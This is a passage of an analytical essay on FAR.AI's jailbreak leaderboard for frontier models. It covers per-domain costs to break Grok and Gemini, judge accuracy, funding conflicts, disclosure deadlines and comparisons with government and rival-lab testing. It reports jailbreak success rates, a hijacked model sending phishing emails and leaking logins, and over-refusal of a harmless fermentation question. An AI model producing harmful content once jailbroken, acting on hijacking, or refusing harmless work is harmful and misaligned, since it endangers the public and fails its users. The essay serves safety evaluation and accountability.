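| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
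| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

FAR.AI's announcement put Grok's price for cyber attacks at $24, about a ninth of the figure in this table. An attacker who skipped the cheap first screening would pay $954. The dollar figures therefore depend heavily on the assumptions, but Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every set the researchers tried. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and leave out the risk of losing an account partway through.

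### Biology, and what the test leaves out

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". FAR.AI's own technical report contradicts this. In that report, none of the 1,500 attacks was universal for biology on any of the four models, and $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain.

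Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, explains the exception in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* He says every lab started with biology because voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and because dangerous questions are easier to separate from innocent ones there than in chemistry. Grok's history suggests that attention mattered. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four areas. Holmstrom and Milgrom would have expected effort to go where outsiders were looking. The leaderboard can't have caused the improvement, since FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 about two weeks before the leaderboard launched.

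The comparison looks fair in most respects. FAR.AI chose the model versions, so no lab could enter a special one, and it left the developers' safeguards on. It ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning setting, which usually makes a model harder to break, and ran the first screening of Claude and GPT at a medium setting. An OpenAI model did the automated judging, which is slightly awkward because OpenAI came joint first. But when people checked a sample of 600 replies, the judge had wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the failed attacks and had missed 24 per cent of the real jailbreaks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

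F5, a company that sells security products, also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August (*capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026).

The test was deliberately easy. It left out adaptive attacks, and FAR.AI describes the result as a minimum standard, which a model can meet and still be insecure. Cognitive Revolution reports that a determined expert could break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models but would need weeks. The first version omits open-weight models, for which FAR.AI is still working out a fair standard. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

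A lab could also do well next time by blocking the 67 techniques and little else. FAR.AI held back some attacks, which it could use to check for such overfitting.

The leaderboard does not penalize models for refusing too much. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service passed him to a different model because it treated the question as biology. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a rival index that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. A lab that wanted to top both rankings would have to train its model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which is closer to what customers want.

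### Money, notice and replies

FAR.AI has the same kind of conflict of interest as Gray Swan. It publishes rankings of labs' models, but it also tests models before release and consults for their developers, according to *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. For example, it red-teamed GPT-5 in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced a large round of funding from several backers, so labs are not its only source of money.

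FAR.AI's published rules are stricter than most. In *We are committed to transparency*, it promises to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from consulting for commercial developers, and reports turning down contracts that limited its right to publish. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, such as an unpatched flaw, but not to protect a company from competitive damage. It also promises to acknowledge funding in its papers. The only firms acknowledged in the leaderboard report are two that supplied experts to check the harmful requests, so if FAR.AI followed its own rule, no developer paid for the report.

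Before publication, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted copy so that they could correct errors and improve their security. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July, so SpaceXAI had at most 16 days' notice. Google could have had up to a month, because the tests on Gemini began two weeks earlier. Software vendors normally get 90 days' notice, but FAR.AI kept the working attacks out of the public version, which makes a short deadline less dangerous for users.

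The labs' responses mostly matched their scores. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, objected that the report was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, since jailbreaks differ in severity, and added that Google was constantly improving its protections. SpaceXAI and OpenAI did not answer a reporter's request for comment, although OpenAI had scored well.

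Shah has a point that FAR.AI counts every universal jailbreak equally and doesn't check whether the dangerous answers are correct. Gleave has the opposite complaint, that one developer treats a serious jailbreak as an emergency while another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap". An agreed scale of severity would help with both problems. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research institute GovAI, found no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them between models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading labs, had proposed a scale. It grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The labs understand these attacks better than most, but they have an interest in which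 ones count as severe.

No documentation shows that Google or SpaceXAI fixed the specific jailbreaks FAR.AI reported. Later results for Google come from a different test, so they don't show whether it fixed those jailbreaks. In November Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time on Gemini 4 Neon, about four times the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

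### Does naming the weak models help attackers?

FAR.AI justifies the leaderboard by arguing that a terrorist whom one model refuses can try another. If that's right, the terrorist can also use the leaderboard to choose which model to try.

FAR.AI's ranking saves amateur attackers some effort. Its low prices assume tools that it built itself, and an amateur without them could waste a lot of time on Claude before trying Grok. FAR.AI can reply that attackers would find out which models are weaker anyway, because some of the techniques that worked take about 15 minutes to find online. The harm is real but probably small, since trying four chatbots is not difficult, and customers and governments need the same information to choose a safer model. Publishing the attacks themselves would be much worse, and F5's August edition does explain a jailbreak alongside its ranking.

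The other reply is that exposure leads to repairs, as it did on average for software flaws. The evidence from AI labs is mixed. In 2025 FAR.AI measured how often models would try to persuade people of extreme and harmful views, and gave the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, newer models from all three companies then tried this far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI credits private disclosure for the drops, so they are weak evidence that public naming leads to repairs. The improvement also didn't last at every company. The title of FAR.AI's follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, ends "GPT and Claude Improved, Gemini Worsened".

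The Chinese company DeepSeek is the clearest counterexample. *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes how a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though DeepSeek had access to it too. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area FAR.AI tested. Exposure seems to speed up repairs mainly at companies that already consider the flaw their problem. At other companies, the publicity helps attackers without getting users a fix.

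### Governments and rivals as testers

The UK AI Security Institute has often published results without naming the models. In its first published evaluations, in May 2024, it called five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) presented the institute's later work on safeguards. Davies's team had broken every leading model, but the time needed to break some had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. These results show that safeguards can improve quickly, but they don't identify whose safeguards improved.

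The institute gets a great deal of access in return. Davies's team has worked with most of the leading labs, including with OpenAI on GPT-5, but a lab that supplies a model before release also decides which version the institute sees. The full terms of these agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell how far a lab can delay or edit the findings. The institute does sometimes name models, as in the evaluations it published in 2026 of the cyber security abilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. A lab would mind a report that its safeguards were broken in ten minutes, but it may not mind one that says its model is good at hacking, since that partly advertises the model.

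The American centre, CAISI, named DeepSeek, reporting that its models were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones and in some cases had sent phishing emails, run malware and given away users' login details. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could choose which version to test without asking, and DeepSeek is not known to have had any say over the text or timing. In the same blog post, CAISI did not identify the weak models in Gray Swan's contest, though the paper it had helped with named them.

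CAISI depends on American labs' cooperation and gets none from DeepSeek, so it had less to lose by naming a foreign company than an American one. The finding was probably still correct, and FAR.AI's later results for DeepSeek support it. But a government that names only foreign companies gives domestic ones little reason to improve.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a third arrangement in August 2025, when they published tests of each other's models. Each lab chose its own tests and ran them on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Each wrote its own report and named every model. They published the reports together, so either lab could in effect have delayed both. Both reports mixed praise with criticism. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI found Claude somewhat easier to jailbreak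 than o3, but good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's.

Rivals that test each other have a reason to be accurate, because each can check and answer the other's claims. They also have a reason to be gentle, because each is the subject of the other's report. The exchange did not include the labs that might have looked worst.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reached another compromise in 2026 by naming the AI platforms it tested without saying which results belonged to which. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes the covert tests, which GAO ran that spring on the four most used AI platforms. GAO labelled the results Platform A to Platform D, so the four companies shared the embarrassment equally. It had also tested two platforms on one scenario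 and two on another, so ranking them would have been difficult even if GAO had matched names to results.

GAO's testers got a feasible plan from all four platforms within 12 hours, whereas Claude and GPT withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. The two results are compatible because GAO's testers used the products in spring, possibly in older versions, and weren't limited to FAR.AI's fixed list of attacks. Someone who saw only GAO's findings would think the four platforms equally unsafe, but might think two of them safe after seeing only FAR.AI's.

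### Access and the right to publish

FAR.AI could name the labs because it needed nothing from them except an account. But it could test models only after they went on sale, when anyone else could attack them too. It also had to judge the safeguards mostly from the outside, whereas a tester inside the company could find out which layer had stopped an attack and whether that layer was about to change.

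In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

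OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information. It can also ask for delays, though not impose them, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse. Even a short delay can matter commercially, because most reviews of a model will already have appeared if a critical report comes out six weeks after launch.

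These terms give the public more than a confidential test would, but they don't produce a ranking. METR now works inside two rival companies and may know better than anyone how they compare, but much of the information it would need for a comparison is confidential, and either company could remove its half of the comparison. The two labs that announced these terms are also the two whose models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, which is roughly what we would expect from the economists' argument about disclosure.

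Google and SpaceX are also under some pressure to accept outside scrutiny. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that they, along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January. Auditors may also report only to the companies that pay them. Unless the companies publish the findings in a comparable form, customers who want to know whether Grok is easier to break than Claude will still have to rely on outsiders such as FAR.AI.
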